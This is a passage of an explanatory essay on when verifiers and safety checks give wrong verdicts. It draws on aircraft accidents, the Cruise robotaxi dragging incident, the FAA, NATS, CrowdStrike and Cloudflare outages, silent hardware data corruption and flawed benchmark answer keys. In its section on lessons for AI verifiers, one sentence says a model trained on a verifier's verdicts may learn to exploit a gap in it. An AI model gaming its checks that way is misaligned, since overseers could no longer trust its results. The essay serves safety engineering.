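Comparing the two vanes would have provided that protection. MCAS could have stayed off whenever their readings disagreed, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft, even though the comparison could not have shown which vane was right. After the accidents, Boeing redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS, according to a company statement reproduced in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. Information for pilots had not been enough to prevent the Ethiopian crash, which the NTSB points out happened four months after Boeing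 told all 737 MAX operators about MCAS.

Both crashes began with the equivalent of a verifier's false rejection. MCAS classified normal flight as dangerous, and its correction caused the harm.

### Two altimeters: Turkish Airlines 1951

The Boeing 737-800, an older model, measures its height above the ground with two radio altimeters. Its autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically, uses the left altimeter and switches to the right one only if the left one detects an error in itself.

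*Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) describes how a false altimeter reading caused the autothrottle on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 to cut engine thrust too early. During the approach, the left altimeter reported a height of −8 feet and classed this value as correct. The autothrottle has a mode that reduces the engines to minimum thrust just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its flaps extended. Because the flaps were extended and the reported height was below 27 feet, the autothrottle cut the thrust while the aircraft was still more than 750 feet above the ground.

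The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which gave the correct height. To keep the aircraft on the glide path as its speed fell, the autopilot had to raise the nose. Each component followed its rules for the height it received, and together they brought the aircraft close to a stall. The agreement procedures of Lamport and colleagues address a similar problem among computers.

The crew had selected a speed of 144 knots. They did not react when the speed fell below it, or when the airspeed display began to flash at 126 knots. The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers went fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover. Nine people died, including all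 three pilots.

The missing check was again a comparison between two readings. The captain's screen showed a height of −8 feet, while the first officer's showed the true height. The pilots had no reason to connect the −8 reading with engine thrust, because neither their manuals nor their training explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter.

In 2004, Boeing had added a warning to a manual that if a radio altimeter was broken before a flight, the associated autopilot or autothrottle was not to be used for the approach and landing. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked whether the same rule should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist has to begin with a failure that pilots can readily identify from an alert, and this failure produced no alert. It added that the second altimeter was a backup. But the backup took over only after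 the first altimeter had detected its own fault. The Board maintained that Boeing should have informed pilots in 2004. A week after the accident, Boeing sent a notice with the known facts to every company flying the 737.

Albright argues in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could cut the thrust in flight and relied on the cockpit's other warnings to alert the crew. If so, Boeing assumed that pilots would correct the automation in time, much as it later did with MCAS.

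### Three data units and a gap in the filter: Qantas 72

The Airbus A330 has far more redundancy. Three data units each supply an independent measurement of the angle of attack to the five flight control computers. Each computer has two channels that check one another. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when data unit 1 began to send false values in short spikes. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the fault to the unit's processor, which probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so that a different measurement could be sent as an angle of attack. The unit marked the spikes as valid because its built-in range checks ran before the stage at which the fault occurred, and most of the spikes were within range anyway.

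For most quantities, Airbus had the computers use the median of the three values. It made an exception for angle of attack because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft and vane 1 sits on the left. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, and a vote would then reject the correct value from vane 1. The computers instead averaged the values from vanes 1 and 2, with two safeguards against false readings.

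The first safeguard dealt with lasting errors. If one unit's value differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The second dealt with brief errors. If value 1 or 2 suddenly moved away from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the current average for one sample, without comparing it with the median or limiting how fast it could change. The designers wanted a fresh value by then because they thought 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could safely fly on an old one.

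These rules handled a single spike, a sudden lasting change and a slow drift. They failed if one spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. Airbus reproduced the accident in a simulator with the following values.

| Moment | Value 1 | Value 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the 1.2-second period | false spike, then normal | about 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
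| At the end of the period | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean an imminent stall, so two protective functions together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. For almost two seconds, the captain's inputs had no effect. The movement threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

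The two channels in the controlling computer read the data at slightly different moments, so they calculated different elevator positions. The system detected the mismatch and transferred control to another computer. The new computer ran the same algorithm on the same spikes, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes after the first dive. Using separate programming teams protects against coding mistakes, but this mistake was in the specification the teams shared.

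Airbus introduced the gap while fixing an earlier problem with the algorithm. It had first planned to reuse the A320's algorithm, but during a test flight in December 1991, two vanes on one side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct vane on the other side. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this, and the redesign introduced the 1.2-second period. The company tested the new version against the situation that had prompted the change and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken, but none of these tests included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

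The safety assessment came closer because Airbus's analysts listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract as a possible consequence of a falsely high angle of attack. The only cause they found was two units giving wrong data at the same time, which they calculated to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. They concluded that no failure of a single unit could defeat the algorithm. They knew about spikes, but had only ever seen a few on any one flight, and the unit's manufacturer had not identified a failure that produced many. The test suite and the analysis had the same gap because both relied on the same experience of how data units fail.

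Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued instructions for crews to switch off the affected unit's data if a related fault message appeared. The same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. Its crew switched the data off after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not suddenly dive. Airbus later rewrote the algorithm, and the maker of the data unit agreed to improve its built-in tests.

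### Two frozen sensors out of three: XL Airways 888T

On 27 November 2008, an XL Airways Germany crew took off from Perpignan, France, in an A320 to check its systems before it went back to its owner. FlightGlobal reports that three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigation, water entered at least two of the three sensors and later froze. The BEA states in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and did not move again.

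A vane that freezes in level flight keeps reporting the small angle that is normal for cruising. The reading stays within the expected range and never jumps, and in this case a second vane gave a similar one. Once the aircraft slowed down and the true angle increased, a third vane that still worked would have looked like the faulty one. The ATSB describes this weakness in the A330's algorithm, where the computers reject the correct value and average the other two if those are wrong by similar amounts. Airbus had identified this possibility when it designed the A320.

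Towards the end of the flight, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check the protection that should keep an A320 from stalling. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the two blocked sensors had disabled this protection. The pilots did not know this and kept slowing down. They lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

MCAS had intervened when it should not have. The A320's protection failed to intervene when it should have, which is a false acceptance.

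*Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, distinguishes between demonstrating the protection, as the crew did, and checking it, as they should have done. A pilot checking whether a protection works has to plan for the possibility that it doesn't, for instance by testing it high enough to recover from a stall. This crew tried it at a relatively low altitude. A developer who feeds a verifier a few bad inputs to show that it rejects them makes a similar mistake if a wrong verdict would have immediate effects.

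The crash also raises doubts about how engineers estimate the chance of a common-cause failure. The one-in-a-billion figure for the A330 came from the manufacturers' analyses of how their data units fail. The A320 crash does not refute that figure, which concerned falsely high angles on a different aircraft. But an analysis of failures inside the units is unlikely to cover a cleaning crew leaving the vanes uncovered, and a single rinse was enough to freeze two of them.

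Covering the vanes would have prevented the fault, and comparing their readings with those of other kinds of sensor could in principle have revealed it. An aircraft that slows down in level flight has to increase its angle of attack to stay up, so a vane that does not move as the airspeed falls indicates a fault. Unlike a vote among vanes, this comparison works even if all three have frozen.

### A robotaxi that misclassified a collision

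The closest case involving AI happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still struck her.

Cruise described what happened next in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which it filed with the US road safety regulator. Its cars had a collision detection subsystem that classified each impact and chose whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. The subsystem misclassified this impact as a side collision, so after an initial stop the car tried to pull over while the pedestrian was still in front of it. It dragged her about 20 feet and left her trapped and seriously injured, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident*.

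Pulling over was the car's fallback manoeuvre, comparable to the baseline controller in the Simplex architecture. The manoeuvre is safe only from certain states, and the car was not in one of them because a person was lying in front of it.

The false input also arose at a different point than on the aircraft. Cruise reported an inaccurate characterisation of the collision but no broken sensor. A verifier that works with categories such as "side impact" depends on the step that turns raw signals into those categories, which can fail even when every sensor works. Cruise did not state in the filing whether a trained model or hand-written rules made the classification.

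The recall covered 950 units of the driving software. Cruise suspended its driverless service on 26 October and wrote an update that it claims would have kept the car stationary. It identified the circumstances by searching its past driving data and running simulations, which took about three weeks because similar situations were rare. The filing is Cruise's own account, so it is weaker evidence than an independent investigation. The regulator, the NHTSA, had separately opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

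### What carries over to AI verifiers

A stall protection system compares one number with one limit. A verifier that judges a model's program or medical advice has a much more complicated specification, so plane crashes don't show how often it would be wrong. But in both, a correct rule can produce a wrong result when a sensor reading is false, regardless of who proposed the action. A faulty scale can cause this error in a dose checker, just as a faulty altimeter can in an autothrottle.

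Designers should not assume that a value is correct because no error was reported. On the Turkish aircraft, the backup was available only after the first altimeter had reported its own failure, and on the Qantas aircraft, the data unit labelled its spikes as valid. An AI verifier often relies on similar signals. If it looks up a dose in a database and the entry is outdated, the lookup still succeeds without an error.

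The accidents also show that erring on the side of intervening does not always make a verifier safe. A car can safely stop too often on an empty road, but unnecessary or unsuitable interventions by MCAS, the Qantas computers and the Cruise car caused harm. Developers need to know what happens when the fallback runs at the wrong moment before they accept frequent false rejections for the sake of safety.

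Many AI systems have a human supervisor as the last check. Boeing had highly trained pilots in that role, but they did not react as quickly as it had assumed when the automation behaved in a way they did not understand. The Qantas crew faced a stream of spurious warnings, and the ATSB accepts that they could not reasonably have identified the faulty unit in the two minutes before the first dive. An AI system's supervisor is unlikely to do better without clear information about which input has failed.

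The gap in the A330's filter existed for more than fifteen years and caused only one accident, because only an unusual fault could produce spikes with the right timing. The rarity of these accidents is less reassuring for AI, because a model trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn to exploit such a gap rather than trigger it only by chance.

### What accident reports cannot measure

Investigators can often reconstruct a mechanism in convincing detail. Airbus's simulations matched the recorded elevator movements on Qantas 72 when the false angle-of-attack reading lasted about 400 milliseconds, which is strong evidence for the explanation. Accident reports are also good at exposing assumptions nobody had questioned, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. But investigators don't always find the original cause. For Qantas 72, the ATSB found that a software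 bug, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely to have triggered the spikes in the angle-of-attack data. It could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

Qantas 72 is one of the few cases that allow an estimate of the failure rate, since the ATSB counted only one such accident in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That suggests a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but with a single event the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Airbus had aimed for less than 10⁻⁹. If the design had met that target, the chance of even one such accident in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent. This is weaker evidence against the design than the 3 per cent suggests, since investigators studied this algorithm because it had failed. Among many safety functions that meet their targets, a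 few will have an accident by chance.

Hindsight also makes earlier faults look like clearer warnings than they were. The Lion Air aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight. The Turkish aircraft had the same altimeter problem twice in its last eight landings, according to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*. The Qantas data unit had produced spikes once before, in September 2006. Nobody knows how many aircraft had similar faults and no accident, so these cases don't show that airlines ignored obvious warnings. The ATSB judged that the data unit's record had not been unusual enough to justify an investigation.

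When computers discard a false reading, the aircraft lands normally and usually nobody investigates. The ATSB considered the A330's filter very effective at handling false angles, but there is no public count of how often it did so. We therefore can't tell from two crashes with one sensor and one crash with three how much safer three sensors are. We would need to know how many faults each design caught, and the ATSB found that even equipment manufacturers lacked complete records of faults, because the industry tracked them poorly unless someone removed the unit for examination.

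## Incident reports and measurements: corrupted and wrong data

The false readings in these accidents were only moments old. A verifier also relies on reference data, which somebody may have stored years earlier.

The wrong limit in the hospital's dose table could come from a failing disk, or from a pharmacist's typing error that a working disk stored exactly as entered. The program that checks doses could also misread a correct table. If it read 10 milligrams per kilogram as 10 milligrams per pound, it would allow a 20-kilogram child about 440 milligrams instead of 200.

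Each fault needs its own remedy. Restoring a clean copy of the table repairs the damage from a disk failure, but it doesn't correct the pharmacist's mistake, which is in every copy, or stop the program from misreading the table.

Four recent outages show how such faults arise in large systems. The operator or a regulator published an account of the cause of each.

### Deleted files: the FAA outage of January 2023

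The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a database of notices that warn flight crews about hazards such as closed runways. Late on 10 January 2023, the service became unreliable. Nolen (2023), then the agency's acting head, told a Senate committee that technicians tried several remedies, including a switch to a backup database. Early the next morning the service seemed to work again, but formatting problems persisted and the FAA rebuilt the databases. At about 7:15 a.m. Nolen stopped all departures in the United States, and they resumed at about 9 a.m. The outage disrupted more than 11,000 flights.

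On the day of the outage, the FAA (2023) traced it to a damaged database file. Eight days later it reported that contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the live database and its backup. Both findings were preliminary. Brewer (2023), the chief records officer of the US government, had asked whether the agency had destroyed public records, and closed the matter after the FAA reported that it had recovered the files from backup tapes.

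Synchronising a backup database keeps it current but also copies errors into it. The FAA now delays synchronisation by an hour so that bad data in one database cannot immediately reach the other. The delay protects the backup only if somebody notices the problem within that hour. The FAA also requires at least two people to be present during maintenance.

The agency noticed this failure because the whole service was unreliable, but a smaller loss would have been harder to spot. If a single notice about a closed runway disappears, a dispatcher who searches for that airport finds no warning, just as if the runway were open. A program that checked flights against the notices would then falsely accept a flight planned for that runway. The FAA said it stopped departures because it needed time to validate the integrity of its safety information.

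### A misread flight plan: UK air traffic control, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans for UK airspace.

A flight plan lists waypoints, named points along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adds further waypoints and passes the plan to NATS, the company that controls aircraft over the UK. A NATS program then finds the part of the route that lies in UK airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how this process failed.

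The program correctly found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace. For the exit, it accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the program skipped both. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found DVL in the original plan. But that entry stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK. The review estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, although international naming standards limit the confusion.

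The resulting route left UK airspace before entering it. The program treated this as a critical error and shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. A backup took over, applied the same logic to the same plan, and shut down too. This all took about 20 seconds. As on Qantas 72, a second computer gave no protection against a logic error that both computers shared.

The flight plan complied fully with international rules, so the data was correct and the program mishandled it. According to NATS, its guide for the manufacturer described logic that would have dealt with this case, but the manufacturer inadvertently left that logic out of the code. The tests used large volumes of past and simulated flight plans, none of which exposed the omission. The program then processed over 15 million plans in five years without causing a delay.

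NATS considers its testing reasonable and argues that the combination of circumstances would have been extremely difficult to predict. That may be true, but comparing the code with the guide step by step could have revealed the missing condition without anyone predicting those circumstances.

The program's check on the route worked, since it kept a nonsensical route away from controllers. The outage became so large because the error stopped every plan, whereas the system normally rejects only a few, which staff enter by hand. The error log did not identify the plan responsible, and the message system kept delivering it, so restarting the software and then the servers did not help. NATS engineers called the manufacturer about four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer isolated the plan some 20 minutes later. Until then, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with around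 800 in a busy hour of automatic processing. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the Civil Aviation Authority review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The program rejected this route because the exit came before the entry. That check would not have caught a wrong waypoint that came after the entry, so controllers might have received a plausible but false route.

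### A validator with the wrong field count: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. The company regularly sends it new detection patterns in configuration files, and a program called the Content Validator checks each file before release. On 19 July 2024, the validator passed a file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

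CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which specified 21 input values for patterns of a certain type, and the Falcon code, which supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. The file released on 19 July contained a pattern with a specific criterion in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

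Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch since February. The company's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate stress test used a pattern that matched any possible value. Several earlier releases worked, but they contained wildcards too, so their success was no evidence that the 21st field was safe.

The validator also missed it, because it checked the new patterns against the definitions file, and both were written for 21 values. The definitions file, which served as the validator's reference data, did not match the software on customers' computers. It probably did match CrowdStrike's intended design, since the company later corrected the code to supply 21 values. Reference data can therefore describe a design accurately and still be wrong about the running system.

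CrowdStrike now compares the two numbers when it builds the software, and Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it. New tests use a specific criterion in every field. The company also tests every new pattern before deployment and releases patterns to customers in stages. Running a pattern through the real software is particularly useful because the result does not depend on whether the definitions file is correct.

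The crash made the fault obvious, but reading past the end of a list does not always cause one, because the program is sometimes allowed to read the memory there. In that case, Falcon would have compared the pattern with unrelated data and could have missed an attack or reported one that did not exist.

### One bad file and two programs: Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and its customers can block requests based on that score. The model reads its list of features from a file that a database query regenerates every few minutes.

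On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see some underlying tables directly. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the query asked for a table's columns without specifying a database, so it now returned the underlying tables' columns as well, and the list more than doubled. The database's answer was accurate, but the program that built the file misinterpreted it and produced a wrong file, which Cloudflare's network then distributed intact.

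The software that handled the traffic could load at most 200 features, and the new list had more. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of this software to a new one. The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old version produced no errors, but it gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many human visitors.

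The same file therefore caused a visible failure in one program and silently wrong verdicts in another. An automated test detected the outage within three minutes. If every customer had still been on the old version, the first sign might have been complaints from people who could not reach a website.

Other Cloudflare services made different kinds of errors. The login service rejected most new users but let nobody through without authentication. The email filter temporarily lost a source of data on senders' reputations and detected spam less accurately, though the company observed no critical effect on customers. A weakened spam filter's false acceptances are much easier to overlook than false rejections at login, which users notice at once.

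Prince reports that Cloudflare plans to check the configuration files it generates itself as strictly as it checks data from users.

### Visible and silent failures

| Incident | Fault | What people noticed | How a similar fault could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, January 2023 | Contractors deleted stored files | An unreliable service, then a stop on departures | A missing notice looks the same as no hazard |
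| UK air traffic control, August 2023 | A program misread a correct flight plan | Automatic processing stopped | A false but plausible route reaches controllers |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A definitions file did not match the running software | Computers crashed | Falcon compares a pattern with unrelated memory |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A program built a wrong file from accurate database output | Error pages | The old software did this when it scored all traffic zero |

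All four incidents became public because something stopped working. A system that keeps running and gives wrong verdicts rarely prompts an investigation, so these incidents don't show that bad data usually stops a system. Of the four, only Cloudflare's old software is confirmed to have silently given wrong verdicts, and this became known because the new software crashed at the same time.

The reports are good evidence of how each failure happened, because they were written with access to code and logs. Their judgements about whether testing was adequate call for more caution, because only the UK incident had an independent review panel and the other accounts come largely from the organisations responsible.

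### Silent data corruption

The FAA's files disappeared because of a human mistake, but hardware can also change data by itself, without any sign. Engineers used to associate this mainly with cosmic rays, which occasionally flip a bit in a memory chip. In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta drew attention to processors that calculate wrongly because of manufacturing defects.

Google's engineers called the affected processor cores "mercurial" because they are right most of the time and fail only with particular instructions, data and temperatures. The consequences listed in tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), a blog post about this work, include corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and the deletion of data still in use. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) also describes errors that appear only with certain data and are hard to reproduce.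 In one case at Meta, a simple calculation wrongly returned zero and rows went missing from a database, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. If the same fault occurred while a verifier was counting failed tests, the verifier could get zero and accept a result it should have rejected.

Meta (2025) puts the current rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older type of bit flip. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 AI chips would contain about ten faulty ones. A defective chip may calculate correctly almost all the time, so the share of faulty devices does not give the probability that a particular verdict is wrong.

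Testing finds only some of the defects. Meta (2022) compared short tests on machines in service with longer tests on machines out of service. The short tests found 70 per cent of the faults within 15 days, while the longer tests might take six months to find them. However, only the longer tests could find the other 30 per cent. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that standard synthetic tests at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, missed more than 60 per cent of defective devices. The true share may be higher, because ByteDance could count only the defects it eventually found.

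The ByteDance researchers studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Faults often developed as the chips aged, and many depended on the data being processed. Passing a test on the day a hospital buys its computer is therefore weak evidence that the dose program will calculate correctly years later.

### Corruption during AI training

Training a large language model takes thousands of chips and many weeks, so rare faults have many chances to occur. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks (cited in Xia, Xu and colleagues, *TrainSDC*, 2026).

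The size of an error depends on which bit changes. Many AI chips use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which eight bits store an exponent. Xia and colleagues point out that if exponent bit j changes from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of

2^(2^j),

and if it changes from 1 to 0, the number shrinks by the same factor. For the lowest bit, j is 0 and the factor is 2, so one flipped bit can turn a dose limit of 10 into 20. For j = 3, the factor is 256.

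Xia and colleagues corrupted the training of two small language models to find out which errors do lasting damage. At 1 per cent of the training steps, they changed four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They then compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of fault-free runs.

Many of the errors caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. A developer who watches only for sudden jumps would miss this more persistent damage. However, the experiment introduced errors far more often than once a week, and it measured loss, not how often the finished models gave wrong answers.

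In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe more obvious damage: sudden jumps in loss, invalid numerical results, and lasting changes to the model's parameters. They largely prevented this harm in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step.

Artificial faults may not resemble real ones, so two studies used defective machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and noted that many defects cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* compared identical training runs on faulty and healthy hardware and found that the effect of the faulty hardware depended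 strongly on how stable the training was.

Xia and colleagues suggest calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results. For other errors in processing the text, they compare each machine with the median of the others. They also rescale the numbers that determine each update, so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it. In tests on two larger models, training stayed close to normal despite injected faults and took 1.65 to 6.76 per cent longer. Calculating twice assumes that a brief fault won't produce the same error both times, but a chip with a permanent defect could repeat its mistake, and the two results would match.

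Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider existing detection methods too slow or too inaccurate for large-scale training. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, they present a system that checks for corruption while training continues.

These experiments concern training, but a chip can also fail while a finished model is in use, for example when the model judges another model's answer. No later training steps dilute such an error, so it can directly affect the verdict. Running the check again on a different chip would usually reveal it.

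### Wrong answer keys

Human errors in reference data seem to be much more common than hardware faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers used in RLVR and related methods, and collects several measured error rates.

| Reference data | Use | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Reference solutions to programming problems | 11% |
| PRM800K | Labels that mark steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong | About 20% |
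| A sample of Text2SQL data | Database queries that answer questions in ordinary language | 62% |

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. These errors were not necessarily wrong stored answers, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

The rates can't be generalised to all answer keys, because researchers are more likely to audit a dataset they already suspect and the 62 per cent refers to a sample. The rates are still high enough to matter to anyone who treats an answer key as the truth. The researchers who found the 62 per cent also collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, and 16.4 per cent of these were correct. In some cases the answer key was incomplete, and in others the program failed to recognise an equivalent answer, such as 0.5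 for 1/2. In the latter cases, as at NATS, a program misread correct data.

A wrong key mostly causes false rejections, because the verifier rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts a wrong answer only if it matches the key. If 11 per cent of the keys in a benchmark are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 89 per cent. A model that scores 95 per cent must have reproduced some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the key during training.

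A faulty reference solution to a programming problem causes the same trouble if the verifier uses it to calculate the expected outputs. Tests that contradict the task can do similar harm even when the reference solution is right. Developers also use labels like those in PRM800K to train models that judge reasoning. A model trained on wrong labels may repeat the mistakes on new problems, where nobody can trace them to a particular entry in the dataset.

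### What data-integrity checks can detect

Engineers use several mechanisms to protect stored data, and each detects different faults.

| Mechanism | Data changed after writing | Data wrong when written | Program misreads correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Detects accidental changes | No | No |
| Digital signature | Detects accidental and deliberate changes | No | No |
| Provenance record | Helps trace the change | Helps trace the source | No |
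| Comparison with an independent source | Yes | Yes, unless both sources contain the same error | Only if the comparison includes the program's output |

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a block of data and stores with it. Another program can later repeat the calculation and compare the results. If a disk error has changed a dose limit from 10 to 20, the two checksums will almost certainly differ. A good 32-bit checksum misses a random change only about once in four billion cases.

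Simpler checksums miss certain errors. An XOR checksum records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. Swapping the limits of two drugs in the table doesn't change it, nor does flipping the same bit in two entries. Xia and colleagues use XOR to compare their repeated calculations, but they include each number's position in one of their checksums, which makes such errors less likely to cancel out.

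A checksum cannot detect a value that was already wrong when the checksum was calculated. If the pharmacist types 20 instead of 10, the computer calculates a valid checksum for the table containing 20. The same happens when a defective processor produces a wrong value and the program then adds a checksum. Error-correcting memory has a similar limitation, because it protects whatever number the processor sends it. The faulty CrowdStrike and Cloudflare files could also have carried valid checksums, since they arrived exactly as the companies had produced them.

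Anyone who deliberately alters the table can calculate a new checksum for it. A digital signature prevents this because producing one requires a secret key. As with signed sensor readings, data with a valid signature can still be wrong, since the holder of the key may have approved a mistake. An old dose table also keeps its valid signature after the hospital replaces it, so the program has to check the version or expiry date.

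Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* cites the FAA outage as a failure of stored data, and recommends cryptographic protection, distributed storage and rigorous backups. Backups helped the FAA. Cryptography could have revealed that files had changed, but would not have stopped staff with legitimate access from deleting them.

A provenance record lists where each value came from, what changed it and when. It can help engineers find the cause of an error they already suspect. At Cloudflare, only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and engineers suspected an attack. If each file had included the name of the server that generated it, they might have spotted the pattern sooner. In the hospital, staff who find one wrong limit could use the record to recheck every other limit from the same source.

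Somebody has to compare a value with an independent source to find out whether it was wrong from the start. The hospital could compare its table with drug manufacturers' published limits. A match is good evidence only if the two sources are unlikely to contain the same mistake, which rules out a backup that copies the live database every few seconds.

Comparing the tables would still not reveal that the program reads kilograms as pounds. To catch that error, staff need to calculate the limits for some patients by hand and compare them with the program's results.

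If checking the whole table by hand is too expensive, the hospital can check a random sample. If 300 sampled entries contain no errors, staff can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all entries are wrong. In a table of 10,000 entries, almost a hundred limits could still be wrong.

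## Audits: how often test suites give the wrong verdict

Auditors look for a test suite's false acceptances and false rejections by running it on programs they already know to be wrong or right. They can't check the suite against a published reference, as a hospital can check its dose table against the manufacturers' limits, because the suite will be used on programs that haven't been written yet.

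### One program and three tests

Suppose a hospital asks an AI model for a function that returns the highest temperature in a list of readings, in degrees Celsius. The model writes this:

```python
def highest(readings):
    top = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r > top:
            top = r
    return top
```

A programmer tests it on readings from a medicine refrigerator, and it passes all three tests. The last row shows readings from a vaccine freezer, which the programmer did not test.

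| Readings | Correct answer | The function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| −20, −18, −19 | −18 | 0 |

The function starts from 0, and no freezer reading is above 0. These readings are a counterexample, and anyone who doubts the audit can run the function on them.

The three tests run every line of the function, so a test coverage tool would report 100 per cent. Random tests would probably miss the bug too. About one in 1,100 random lists of ten whole numbers between −100 and 100 is all negative, so a hundred random lists have a 9 per cent chance of exposing the bug. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, found a similar weakness in random tests when they used test inputs to choose among 64 candidate programs for programming contest problems. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the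 official inputs worked much better than 64 random ones.

False rejections are harder to prove. Suppose another test gives the function an empty list and requires the answer "None". The hospital's request doesn't mention empty lists, so a program that reports an error instead fails the test but arguably meets the request. An auditor can run the program to confirm that it fails, but someone still has to judge whether the request allows it to report an error.

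### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023, EvalPlus gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, about 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' scores, and the largest drop ranged from 19.3 to 28.9 per cent depending on the measure. Those models are now obsolete, but later audits also reran existing programs on stronger tests.

Newer benchmarks use whole software projects. In a SWE-bench task, the model writes a patch to resolve an issue, which is a bug report or feature request from an open-source project. The hidden tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue, and their solution, the reference patch, passes them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

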